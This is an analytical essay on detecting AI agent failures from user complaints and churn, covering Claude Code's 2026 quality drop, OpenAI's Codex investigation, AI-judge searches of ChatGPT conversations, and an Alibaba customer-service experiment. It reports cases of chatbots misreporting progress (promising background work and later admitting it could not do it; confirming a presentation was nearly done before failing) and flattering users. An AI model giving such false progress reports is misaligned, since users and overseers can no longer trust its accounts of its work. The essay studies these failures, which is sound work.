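Detecting small drops takes many runs, though. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and a change reduces this to 67%. A company would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number, but a suite of a few hundred tasks could easily miss the change.

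A test could also have caught the caching bug by leaving a session idle for an hour and then continuing it for several turns. Anthropic later gave its automated code reviewer the faulty change and the surrounding code, and the reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after it shipped the bug, so customers could not have used that model to prevent a similar mistake at the time.

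The lower effort setting is different because Anthropic's tests had detected the loss of quality. The company decided that the time saved was worth it, but complaints showed that many users disagreed. Scores on coding tasks could not have settled this, because they don't measure how much users care about the loss.

Anthropic added a startup notice and a visible control so that users unhappy with medium effort could raise it, but most left it at medium. From telemetry alone, the company could reasonably have concluded that the change was popular. Instead, it acted on the complaints and reversed the change on 7 April.

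Leaving a default alone is weak evidence of liking it, because people overlook notices and may not connect a poor answer with a setting. Medium effort may also have suited most people's work, with the complaints coming from a minority with harder tasks. Anthropic hasn't published results for the two groups, so readers can't tell from its account which explanation is right. A company in the same position could assign the default at random and compare how often users in each group have to correct or redo the agent's work.

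### Right about the fault, wrong about the cause

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, who filed it on GitHub on 2 April. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents the same data, which comes from 6,852 session files from a few programming projects. Claude itself analysed the files. In the good period, from 30 January to 12 February, the user interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls. By late March, the rate had risen to 11.4, and the number of files the agent read per edit had fallen from 6.6 to about 2.

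Experienced users interrupt more than beginners, so comparing a user's interruptions with that user's own past is more informative than comparing different people. But this user's work had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to ten or more in March. The user then gave up running sessions in parallel and went back to supervising just one. This is the closest the case comes to measuring abandonment, and it involves only one user.

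The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's account very well. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the first week of February to 2.8 in the third, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The user blamed a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that this affected only the display, but added that since 9 February the model had by default adapted how much it reasoned. That may be a fourth cause, or the user's tasks may have become harder. The logs are good evidence that something got worse for this user, but much weaker evidence of why.

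Other widely shared evidence was poor. On 12 April, BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark that measures how often models make up answers, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% accuracy to 68.3%. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both, accuracy had fallen from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. By Anthropic's dates, none of its three mistakes was active that day, though some users may not yet have installed the fixes. Public anger can therefore continue after a fault has gone, and a company that dated the fault by the volume of posts would look for it in the wrong week.

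Some users may not have noticed anything. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that people who work alongside the agent see a drop in quality immediately, while in an automated pipeline the damage may not appear until several tasks later. If so, companies that give agents the most independence would be the slowest to complain.

### The same pattern in 2025

Anthropic had gone through something similar in August and September 2025, when three bugs affected the computers that run its models. These bugs reached the Claude chatbot as well as Claude Code and the API, so the complaints were about chatbots and agents alike. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes them:

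- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.
- A misconfiguration corrupted the output of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for between a few days and just over a week, starting on 25 August.
- A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, mishandled the step in which the model narrows its choice of the next word to the most probable candidates. This affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

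As in 2026, the symptoms differed between users. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some users got odd characters or broken code and others just worse answers, and that Anthropic's internal checks missed the problems at first. In its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs.

The dates in that record allow a rough check of whether complaints follow failures. The first bug began on 5 August and affected a small percentage of requests for more than three weeks. It got worse on 29 August, a few days after another bug had started. Developers were sharing examples widely by late August, so complaints seem to have spread at about the same time as the failures. Nobody has published weekly counts of complaints or failures. A bug that stayed as small as the first one was in early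 August might not draw enough complaints to stand out.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places and better tools for investigating user feedback. Less than six months later, users were again reporting problems that its evaluations did not at first reproduce. The 2026 mistakes were in a different layer, so they don't show that the promised checks were useless. An evaluation that called the model through the API would have found nothing wrong in March 2026, because the API was working properly. A company has to test the product as customers use it, including in sessions left open overnight.

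### Looking for churn behind a known fault

Neither case shows that faults made customers leave. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. But Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion, more than triple its level at the end of 2025, and the company had published no subscriber numbers. A company growing that fast can lose many disappointed customers while its revenue and subscriber totals still rise.

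Published cases that trace measured churn to a specific fault in an agent are hard to find. The closest is OpenAI's October 2025 investigation of its coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that public complaints had increased since mid-September, although neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics showed a problem. The team trained models to predict hourly user retention from details of each request, including the software version, the time of day, the customer's plan and the hardware that handled it. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware.

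The evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, and the retention analysis gave this "some support". OpenAI removed the machines. Tibo doesn't say how large the effect on retention was, and staying for another hour isn't the same as remaining a customer. The team also had evaluations of the same hardware, so it didn't find the fault from retention data alone. Still, a retention model that includes the technical details of each request can point to a particular component, which an overall churn rate can't.

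Other findings show why overall figures stayed flat. Some users had reported that Codex switched languages mid-sentence, and the team traced this to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Even if the user had left for good after every affected session, the share of sessions ending in a departure would have risen by at most 0.25 percentage points. Normal weekly variation could hide an increase that small, but a developer who gets an answer partly in another language is likely to report it.

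The team also investigated complaints that Codex had become slow, although its measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the agent was retrying failed steps with longer and longer time limits, so users waited longer for the task to finish even though the servers were quick. The response-time metric did not capture this delay. Overall, Tibo found several small faults and a shift towards more complicated use behind the complaints, but no single large fault.

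Two companies have compared retention with signs of failure across many users, but neither traced departures to a particular fault. In *The Eval Signal That Predicts 3x Agent Retention*, Goel and Hegde studied more than 20,000 experienced customers of Amplitude, which sells software for analysing product use, after it launched an agent. They grouped sessions by outcome, from clean successes to dead ends. Among people who already used the agent, weekly retention in every group was within 5% of the average. The customers who stayed longest also had the most bad experiences, presumably because they used the agent most and gave it the hardest work.

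First sessions mattered more. New users who had a failure-free first session and saved something the agent made were three times as likely to be using it four weeks later as those whose first session triggered a failure flag. This comparison leaves out people who had a clean first session but saved nothing, and those who saved a chart may already have had a real need for the agent. Amplitude also sells the kind of analysis the article recommends, and Goel and Hegde describe the pattern among their most retained users as correlation, not causation. Still, the results suggest that churn among established users would be a poor way to detect this agent's failures. Account cancellations would have shown even less, because bad first sessions didn't drive people away from Amplitude's other products.

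At Rork, which builds mobile apps from users' descriptions, an AI model scores each user message from −10 ("Nothing works anymore") to +10 (a request to prepare the app for release). Kryzhanouski (2025), in *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale*, reports that these scores had a 67% correlation with 30-day retention, compared with 34% for satisfaction surveys and 41% for how often people used the product. Predicting who will stay isn't the same as detecting failures, because someone preparing an app for release is committed to the project and will probably return even if the agent makes mistakes. Rork also found that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons made failures look more common than they were, because users whose app had crashed pressed the button and satisfied users often didn't.

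Cursor, another maker of coding agents, avoids some of these problems by giving different users different versions of its harness and comparing the results. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz measure how much of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed intervals, and have a language model read users' replies. In their experience, pasting in an error message is a reliable sign that the agent failed, and moving on to the next feature is a strong sign that it succeeded. They don't report how often these readings agree with an independent check of the code.

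*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) compared versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands using feedback from a platform with more than 15,000 users, and found substantial discrepancies between user satisfaction and benchmark results. The ratings therefore contain information that the benchmarks don't, but that information isn't necessarily about faults, since users may have preferred a faster or friendlier agent.

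### Searching conversations for unhappy users

OpenAI has tried to find failures without waiting for users to report them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. The judges then checked whether a mistake by ChatGPT could explain the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar cases. The study covers sentiment in chatbot conversations, and only for users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data.

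Conversations with worsening sentiment were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. In one such conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and complained that all the data was gone. Because the code matched one reading of the request, the mistake would have been hard to detect in a test without the user's reaction.

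In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry. ChatGPT then contradicted its earlier progress reports and admitted that it could not do the work. Reporting work that hasn't been done is the kind of misbehaviour that matters most for agents. The judge could detect it without access to ChatGPT's internal records because the contradiction was in the text. But the contradiction appeared only after hours of waiting, and if the user had closed the window after the first promise, the conversation would have shown no sign of the failure.

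Some problems were found partly by luck. The judges flagged one conversation because the user's messages were full of distress. The distress was in a plea for a gift card that the user had asked ChatGPT to polish, possibly as part of a romance scam, and was not a reaction to ChatGPT's answers.

A doubled risk sounds like a strong signal, but how useful it is depends on how common violations and unhappy users are. Sheahan doesn't give those rates, so the following example assumes them. Suppose that 1% of conversations contain a violation and 10% show worsening sentiment. Let *r* be the violation rate in the other 90%, so that the rate in the flagged conversations is 2*r*. Then

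$$0.10 \times 2r + 0.90 \times r = 0.01$$

which gives *r* ≈ 0.91% and a rate of about 1.8% among the flagged conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 contain a violation and 10,000 are flagged. The flagged group contains about 182 of the violations, or 18%, and the other 818 are in conversations where the user's mood didn't get worse. Reading 10,000 conversations at random would have found about 100.

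Worsening sentiment has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 here. Flagging therefore makes a search for examples nearly twice as efficient, which is worthwhile when each reading costs money. A company can't use it to work out how many violations there are, or to conclude that a week with few flags had few violations. The flagged tenth would contain half of all violations only if the risk there were nine times as high as elsewhere, and it is only about twice as high.

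The search also depends on users becoming unhappy, so it would have been a poor way to detect the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter its users.

Sheahan tested how accurately three OpenAI models judged conversations that human experts had labelled, asking each model to score the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5 matched the experts' severity scores better than o3 did, and o3 did better than o1. The models ranked the same way on F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that get flagged). GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current judges are probably better.

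The test set contained a higher share of problems than real traffic does, so a judge's precision would be lower on real traffic. In the example, 182 of the 10,000 flagged conversations contain a violation. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound conversations would report about 164 real violations and 982 false ones, so only about one report in seven would be correct. On a test set where half the conversations were bad, nine in ten of the same judge's reports would be correct. The doubled rate may also be partly circular. If one judge decides both whether the user is upset and whether ChatGPT misbehaved, finding that the user is upset may make a finding of misbehavior more likely.

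### What a judge misses without the complaint

Sheahan's judges could read the user's reaction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such reactions add. They collected objections that users had made in real chatbot conversations and first removed those that reflected personal needs, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and only afterwards said it should have been vegan. A model judged that only 47.9% of the objections would help other people who asked the same question, so by that estimate more than half were not evidence of a general fault.

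For 1,000 of the remaining cases, the researchers asked two models to improve the original answer, once with the user's objection and once without. An AI judge then decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 89% of cases with the objection and 70% without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

They also ran a version of the experiment in which they damaged good answers on purpose, so they knew the right answer. For example, they changed a command to delete inactive accounts into one that deleted all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6% of the damaged answers when it received an objection that explained the fix and 86.3% when it received no objection, so it could find most of the errors alone but needed some pointed out.

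Next, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the objection. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem, so the judge should have chosen it. On the real conversations, the judge failed to choose it in 66% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 46% for Qwen's. On the deliberately damaged answers, it failed in 45% and 19% of cases, respectively. The judge tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of content.

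Models also seem to be worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% if it had needed feedback. If a company uses an AI judge to decide which complaints to believe, the judge is most likely to dismiss complaints about errors that similar models overlook, and automated evaluations are likely to have missed those errors too.

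The results on real conversations are less reliable than those on damaged answers. Human annotators checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a revision had solved the problem. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.81 for the damaged answers but only 0.24 for the real ones. For the real conversations, the judge could only check whether a revision had done what the user asked, and users are sometimes wrong. A revision that followed a user's mistaken request would count as a repair, and the second judge would be right to prefer the other one. The failure rates of 66% and 46% could therefore be too high.

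The experiment with damaged answers also compared different amounts of feedback. An objection that explained how to fix the error raised the repair rate by 9 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. One that only identified the problem raised it by 6 to 17 points, and one that only said "wrong" raised it by 3 to 10. A user who leaves without complaining provides even less information, because the company must first work out whether anything was wrong.

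## Separating agent failure from other reasons for leaving

When users leave without saying why, a provider has to consider causes that have nothing to do with the agent's reliability. Someone may cancel a coding agent subscription because the agent broke their code, because the price went up, or because they finished the project they bought it for. Other circumstances hide failures by keeping customers from leaving. A company with two years left on its contract will usually stay even if the agent keeps getting things wrong.

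The table lists nine such explanations and the direction in which each misleads a provider that treats churn as a measure of faults.

| Explanation | What happens | Churn makes faults look |
|---|---|---|
| Price and usage limits | Users leave an agent that works but costs too much or runs out | More common |
| Better competitor | Users leave an agent that works as well as it did before | More common |
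| Fading novelty | Curious people try the agent, then lose interest | Less common at launch, more common later |
| Seasonal need | Users have less work for the agent in some months | More common in quiet months, less common in busy ones |
| Poor onboarding | New users never learn what the agent can do | More common, mostly in the first months |
| Harder cases | Customers give the agent more difficult work, so it fails more often | More common, as if the agent had got worse |
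| Dislike of machines | Users leave even though the agent did the task | More common |
| Lock-in | Unhappy customers can't easily leave | Less common |
| Survivorship | The remaining users have adapted to the fault or never met it | Less common |

### Leaving a working agent, staying with a failing one

Price is hard to separate from reliability as a reason for leaving. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), an article on a site that compares AI subscriptions, found that talk of cancelling in recent forum threads was most prominent among subscribers who had a fixed dollar allowance and spent it on expensive models. One subscriber paying $200 a month for Cursor complained that a single small task had used about 21% of the monthly quota. A handful of angry threads can't show how many people left over price. A fault can also use up an allowance, as the caching bug in Claude Code apparently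 did, so a customer who cancels "because of the limits" may be leaving because of a bug.

New customers also leave faster than old ones in many businesses. *Explainability, risk modeling, and segmentation based customer churn analytics for personalized retention* (2025) estimated that the share of an online retailer's customers who remained fell from about 95% at the start to between 86% and 88% by the sixth month. It then took more than another year to fall to between 76% and 78%. If an agent's customers behave similarly, growth alone can raise churn. Suppose 8% of new customers and 2% of established ones leave each month. Overall churn is 3.2% when new customers make up a fifth of the total and 5% when they make up half, even though the agent is the same. Comparing customers with the same tenure removes this effect.

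*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a clear seasonal pattern in the ChatGPT logs donated by 36 American undergraduates. The students wrote much less during the spring break, the summer and the December holidays. A provider that compared June with May would have seen a sharp fall in use, even if its answers had improved.

In the same logs, wrong or inconsistent answers in one week predicted less use the following week, but over the whole period, students who got more of them kept using ChatGPT for longer. As with Amplitude's most retained users, this may be because people who keep using a product meet more of its failures. The long-run result is fragile because Ammari and colleagues estimated the influence of 23 features from only 36 people, and each student's record ended when they donated it.

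Some people keep using an agent despite serious failures because they find it useful. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes Rhonda, an American business owner who asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It confirmed several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. Rhonda was among the participants who felt that AI had made them more capable, and such errors did not significantly change how much that group used it. Retention figures would not have revealed that the chatbot had misreported its progress.

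Others stay because leaving is expensive. In Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026), a developer prefers the interface of OpenCode, a rival coding agent, but complains that a Claude subscription, which is cheaper than paying for each use, doesn't cover it. This is one person's complaint about one pricing rule, but while such users keep paying, their dissatisfaction doesn't show up in the provider's churn figures.

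### Deciding at random who gets the agent

The best way to rule out most of these explanations is to choose at random which users get the agent, or which version each user gets. A price rise, a competitor's launch or the summer holidays will then affect both groups about equally, so none of them can explain a large difference between the groups.

Novelty is an exception, because only one group has something new. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which draws on experiments at Microsoft, estimates novelty effects from how the gap between the groups changes during the experiment. If the gap shrinks week by week, the novelty may be wearing off, but anything else that weakened the effect during those weeks would also shrink the gap.

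A randomised comparison also assumes that the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other, a condition that *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) sets out formally. This assumption can easily fail in tests of agents. If users of a faulty version complain on a forum, users of the sound version may read the posts and cancel too, so the experiment will understate the harm.

The choice of control group determines what the experiment measures. If one group of customers gets an agent and the other gets a person, the difference between the groups includes the effect of any dislike of dealing with a machine. Comparing last month's version of the agent with this month's gives a better measure of the update's effect, because both groups are dealing with a machine.

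Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether errors themselves make people less willing to use an AI tool. They showed 577 American adults a tool drawing ten diagrams and randomly varied whether it got one, three or five wrong. Each participant then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

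Participants who took the tool's record at face value would have valued an attempt at 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids low. But if people react this weakly to failures they have just watched, their later departures may also be a weak signal of failure. The experiment measured willingness to pay for a diagram tool, so it doesn't show how often users would leave an agent.

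### What happened at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, run in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent, while another 345 worked as before. The paper analyses the 680,676 chats these workers handled. The data cover ratings, repeat contacts and escalations, but not whether customers left Taobao.

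The agent handled only standardised requests, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It used the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out the problem, asked questions and followed the company's standard procedures. A worker could watch the conversation and take it over at any time. Software also handed the chat to the worker if the request was beyond the agent's abilities or the customer seemed frustrated. Workers who had an agent still handled all other chats themselves.

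Nobody had the agent for the first two weeks of the month. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed over the next 17 days. A sales promotion or a delivery problem would have affected both groups. Harder cases are also an unlikely explanation, because Alibaba's routing software assigned cases without regard to workers' performance, and the mix of problems stayed about the same.

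Among the chats that the agent was eligible to take, Wang and colleagues report three results:

- **Duration:** chats became 16.8% shorter. The estimate is a difference in logarithms, which converts to about 15.5%.
- **Repeat contact:** the share of customers who came back within seven days did not change detectably.
- **Ratings:** the average fell by 0.412 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

The agent may have affected repeat contact even though no change was detected. The estimated rise was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to +5.2. Across all chats, 43% of customers came back, so the agent could have made no difference or raised repeat contact by around an eighth. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The agent may therefore have solved slightly fewer problems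 than the human workers, but the fall in ratings is much clearer.

### Why ratings fell more clearly than resolution

Wang and colleagues grouped the agent's chats by how they ended and matched each one with a similar chat that a worker in the control group had handled alone. The table shows how the agent's chats differed from their matches, with durations converted from logarithms.

| How the agent's chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact (percentage points) | Rating (points) |
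|---|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6, not significant | −0.86 |
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4, not significant | −0.01, not significant |
| Software escalated a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2, weak evidence | −0.52 |

In the top row, where the agent handled the whole chat, customers came back about as often as they did after talking to a person but gave much lower ratings. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the way the agent communicated. That would also explain why ratings held up after technical escalations, in which a person finished the job. A company that took the low ratings as a sign of unsolved problems would have looked for the wrong fault.

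Repeat contact is an imperfect measure of resolution, because a customer who gave up on a refund after a discouraging chat would not come back either. So the agent's style is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it separately, which it could have done by giving the same solutions in different words.

Both measures got worse when customers were frustrated. The software usually detected the frustration late in the chat, and the workers who took over put in less effort. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation, and were less likely to explain things or follow up without being asked. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers saw these chats as lost causes. Pay may also have mattered, since workers earned a quality bonus on chats the agent couldn't take, while their pay for eligible chats depended on volume.

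These comparisons are weaker evidence than the overall result because Alibaba didn't assign escalations at random. Wang and colleagues matched the chats on what was known at the start, including the type of problem, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's past performance. But nobody knew at the start whether the customer would become frustrated. Suppose a customer politely asks for a refund that the rules forbid, and would get angry with anyone who refused. If the agent refuses, the chat goes into the frustrated group and may be matched with a human chat that began just as politely but ended happily. The agent and the late handover then get the blame for anger that the refund rules caused.

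For chats without an escalation, the same bias should favour the agent, because that group excludes conversations in which the software or the worker saw trouble, while the matched human chats include some that went badly. Ratings still fell by 0.86 points, which makes that result harder to dismiss. But the 48% time saving is probably too high, since chats that went smoothly would have been shorter anyway.

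Another weakness is that customers rated only 17% of all chats. The response rate was similar for workers with and without the agent, but the agent's own chats were such a small part of the total that their rate could have differed without changing the overall rate much. In the comparison for frustrated customers, 446 of 1,908 chats (23%) had a rating, compared with 15% to 17% in the other three comparisons. If customers rated the matched human chats at the usual 17%, they rated about 30% of the chats in which the agent had frustrated them. Frustrated customers therefore seem to have been more likely to leave a rating, so the average may understate how satisfied the agent's customers were overall.

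The agent dates from May 2024, and models have improved a lot since then. A current agent might communicate well enough to avoid most of the loss in ratings. The experiment's design is still useful, and its results warn that ratings can fall sharply even when resolution barely changes.

### Releasing a change in stages

A provider that can't assign users at random can often release a change to some customers before others. It can then use difference-in-differences, the same calculation that Wang and colleagues used. Let *A* be the churn rate among customers who get the change and *B* the rate among those still waiting, with 0 for the period before the release and 1 for the period after it:

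$$\text{effect} = (A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

Suppose churn rises from 5.0% to 6.2% among customers with the new version, and from 4.0% to 4.7% among those waiting for it. Something other than the new version was driving customers away from both groups, so we subtract the second increase from the first. The estimated effect of the new version is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 percentage points. Looking only at customers who had it would have given 1.2 points, more than double that estimate.

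The calculation assumes parallel trends. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of software projects that adopted Cursor at different times, explains that this means the groups would on average have followed similar paths without the change. The groups can start with different levels of churn, as long as nothing else would have changed the gap between them. Providers often break this condition by offering a new version to their keenest customers first. If those customers' enthusiasm was about to fade anyway, the calculation would wrongly attribute the resulting churn to the new version.

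Random assignment makes the parallel trends assumption much safer at Alibaba than it would be for an ordinary release. Without random assignment, a provider can check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier months, but this doesn't prove that they would have continued to do so. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that a provider can't test the assumption itself when all affected customers get the change at once, while a staggered release allows partial tests.

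If the gap was already widening, *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) suggests extending the earlier trend. For example, if the keen customers' churn had been rising by 0.1 points a month relative to everyone else's, the provider would expect another 0.1 points each month and attribute only the excess to the new version. This still assumes that the trend would have continued at the same pace without the new version.

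When a release is staggered, comparing a newly updated group with one updated earlier can make a faulty version appear to reduce churn. Suppose a fault raises churn by one percentage point in a customer's first month with the new version and by three points from the second month on. Group A gets the version in March, group B in April and group C in May. In April, B's churn rises by one point, while A's rises by another two, from one point above normal to three. Subtracting A's change from B's gives 1 − 2 = −1, as if the faulty version had reduced churn. Comparing B with C, which doesn't have the new version yet, gives the correct first-month effect of +1.

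The traditional regression for this kind of data mixes both sorts of comparison, so it can be biased when an effect grows or shrinks over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* uses a newer estimator designed to avoid this bias. Studies of agent faults are likely to need one too, because users may take weeks to notice a fault and longer to give up.

### Sorting departures by cause

Some providers ask departing customers for a reason. A competing-risk model uses the answers to estimate a separate rate of leaving for each cause. The hazard *H(t)* is the probability that a customer who is still there at the start of period *t* leaves during it, and for small risks it is approximately the sum of the hazards from each cause *j*:

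$$H(t) = \sum_{j} H_j(t)$$

Braun and Schweidel (2011), in *Modeling Customer Lifetimes with Multiple Causes of Churn*, applied such a model to a telephone company's customers. They separated causes the company could influence, such as poor service, from those it couldn't, such as a customer moving away. In a survey they cite of 765 business owners who had cancelled an electronic payment service, 57% of the cancellations were for reasons beyond the bank's control.

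Their model also shows why fixing a fault keeps fewer customers than the exit survey suggests. Suppose an agent loses 1% of its customers each month because of faults and 4% for other reasons. Out of 1,000 customers, about 92 will leave because of faults within a year, and 540 will remain. If the provider fixes every fault, 613 will remain, a gain of only 73. The other 19 of the 92 will still leave within the year, but for other reasons. Braun and Schweidel call this the damper effect.

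The model assumes that the recorded reasons are correct and that, after adjusting for known differences between customers, the causes act independently. The usual method treats customers who leave for a different reason as if they had been lost to follow-up. *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* points out that this assumes their loss is uninformative. Customers who left over price, for example, must have been no more likely than others to leave later over a fault had they stayed.

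That is hard to believe of AI agents. A customer may be happy to pay $200 a month until the agent deletes a week's work, and then tick "too expensive" in the exit survey. The model would record a departure over price, although the customer would have stayed if the agent had worked. Missed payments are easier to identify because the billing system records them. *A New Approach to Proportional Hazards Modeling for Estimating Customer Lifetime Value* (2022) models them separately from voluntary departures, so at least an expired card isn't counted as dissatisfaction with the agent.

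### Comparing with something the fault could not affect

Epidemiologists often check for hidden causes with a negative control, an outcome that the suspected cause can't influence. If that outcome also changes, something else is affecting it. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for this check. The suspected cause must not affect the control, and the same distortions must be able to affect both the control and the outcome of interest.

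For example, the Claude Code mistakes of spring 2026 didn't affect programs that called the model directly through Anthropic's API, so Anthropic could have compared cancellations by Claude Code subscribers with departures by API customers. If both had risen together, a competitor's new model would have been a more likely cause than a bug in the harness. But the comparison couldn't have separated the effect of the mistakes from that of the tighter session limits of the same period, because both affected subscribers.

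At Alibaba, the agent indirectly affected even the chats it couldn't take. Their ratings rose by 0.091 points compared with the control group's, because workers with fewer routine chats to type switched away from the difficult ones less often and gave them more attention. These chats look like an ideal control because the same workers handled them on the same days without the agent. But if Wang and colleagues had used them as one, they would have put the agent's effect on ratings at about −0.50 instead of −0.41.

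Finding no change in a negative control is only mildly reassuring. *Negative controls*, a discussion of the method's limits, warns that two biases can cancel out. A competitor's launch could drive API customers away in the same month that a price cut brought others back, leaving the total flat. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how small a change must be to count as no change, so that nobody can adjust the threshold after seeing the result.

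### How many users it takes to see a fault

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a fault that affects few people. At Alibaba, the average rating fell by 0.412 points in chats eligible for the agent. Those chats were too small a share of the total for the fall to show in the average across all chats, which rose by a statistically insignificant 0.055 points.

Churn has the same problem. Suppose that 5% of users normally leave each month, and that a new version contains a fault so bad that half of the users who meet it leave. If the fault affects a share *f* of users, churn with the new version is

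$$p_1 = (1-f)\times 0.05 + f \times 0.50$$

When the fault affects 1% of users, this is 5.45%, only 0.45 percentage points above the normal rate, *p*₀. The number of users that a randomised experiment needs in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. The result is about 38,000 users per group. With groups that size, around 1,900 users would leave the old version and 2,070 the new one.

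If the fault affects only 0.1% of users, the difference shrinks to 0.045 percentage points, and each group needs about 3.7 million users. The formula squares the difference, so a fault that is ten times rarer needs roughly a hundred times as many users. Few agent providers have 7.4 million users to divide between two versions for a month.

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that users decide independently and that everyone who leaves because of the fault does so within the month. If a customer organisation cancels for all its staff at once, the experiment needs enough organisations, however many people work in them.

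The experiment can be much smaller if the provider knows which users could have encountered the fault. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) explains that including unaffected users dilutes an effect and adds noise, so experimenters often analyse only the users who reached the feature they changed. To detect a rise in churn from 5% to 50% among those users, the formula gives about 12 users per group. The formula is unreliable for such small groups, so the table uses 20.

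| Share of users affected | Users per group, comparing everyone | Users per group, comparing only those affected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 520 | 200 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.7 million | 20,000 |

The last column shows how many users a group needs in order to include 20 who would encounter the fault. The provider must also be able to identify the equivalent users in the group with the sound version. This would have been possible for the Claude Code caching bug, because the provider could tell from the logs who had returned to a session after an idle hour, whichever version they had. The method also assumes, as *Zero to Hero* (2021) states, that the change has no effect on anyone outside the selected group.

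But a provider can select the affected users only if it already suspects where the fault is. If it tests a hundred possible conditions, such as long sessions, old hardware or a particular language, it should expect about five to look harmful by chance at the 5% level. A provider can therefore use churn to find a fault that affects a large share of users, or to measure the damage from a rarer fault that has already been located. The overall churn rate will almost never reveal an unknown fault that affects one user in a thousand, even if it drives half of those users away.

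The users who left are still worth studying, because in the example the rare fault affects one user in 1,000 overall but about one in 100 of those who leave. An engineer who read the final sessions of 300 departed users would expect to see the fault about three times, if it left a trace in the logs.

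## Recognising harmful behaviour that users like

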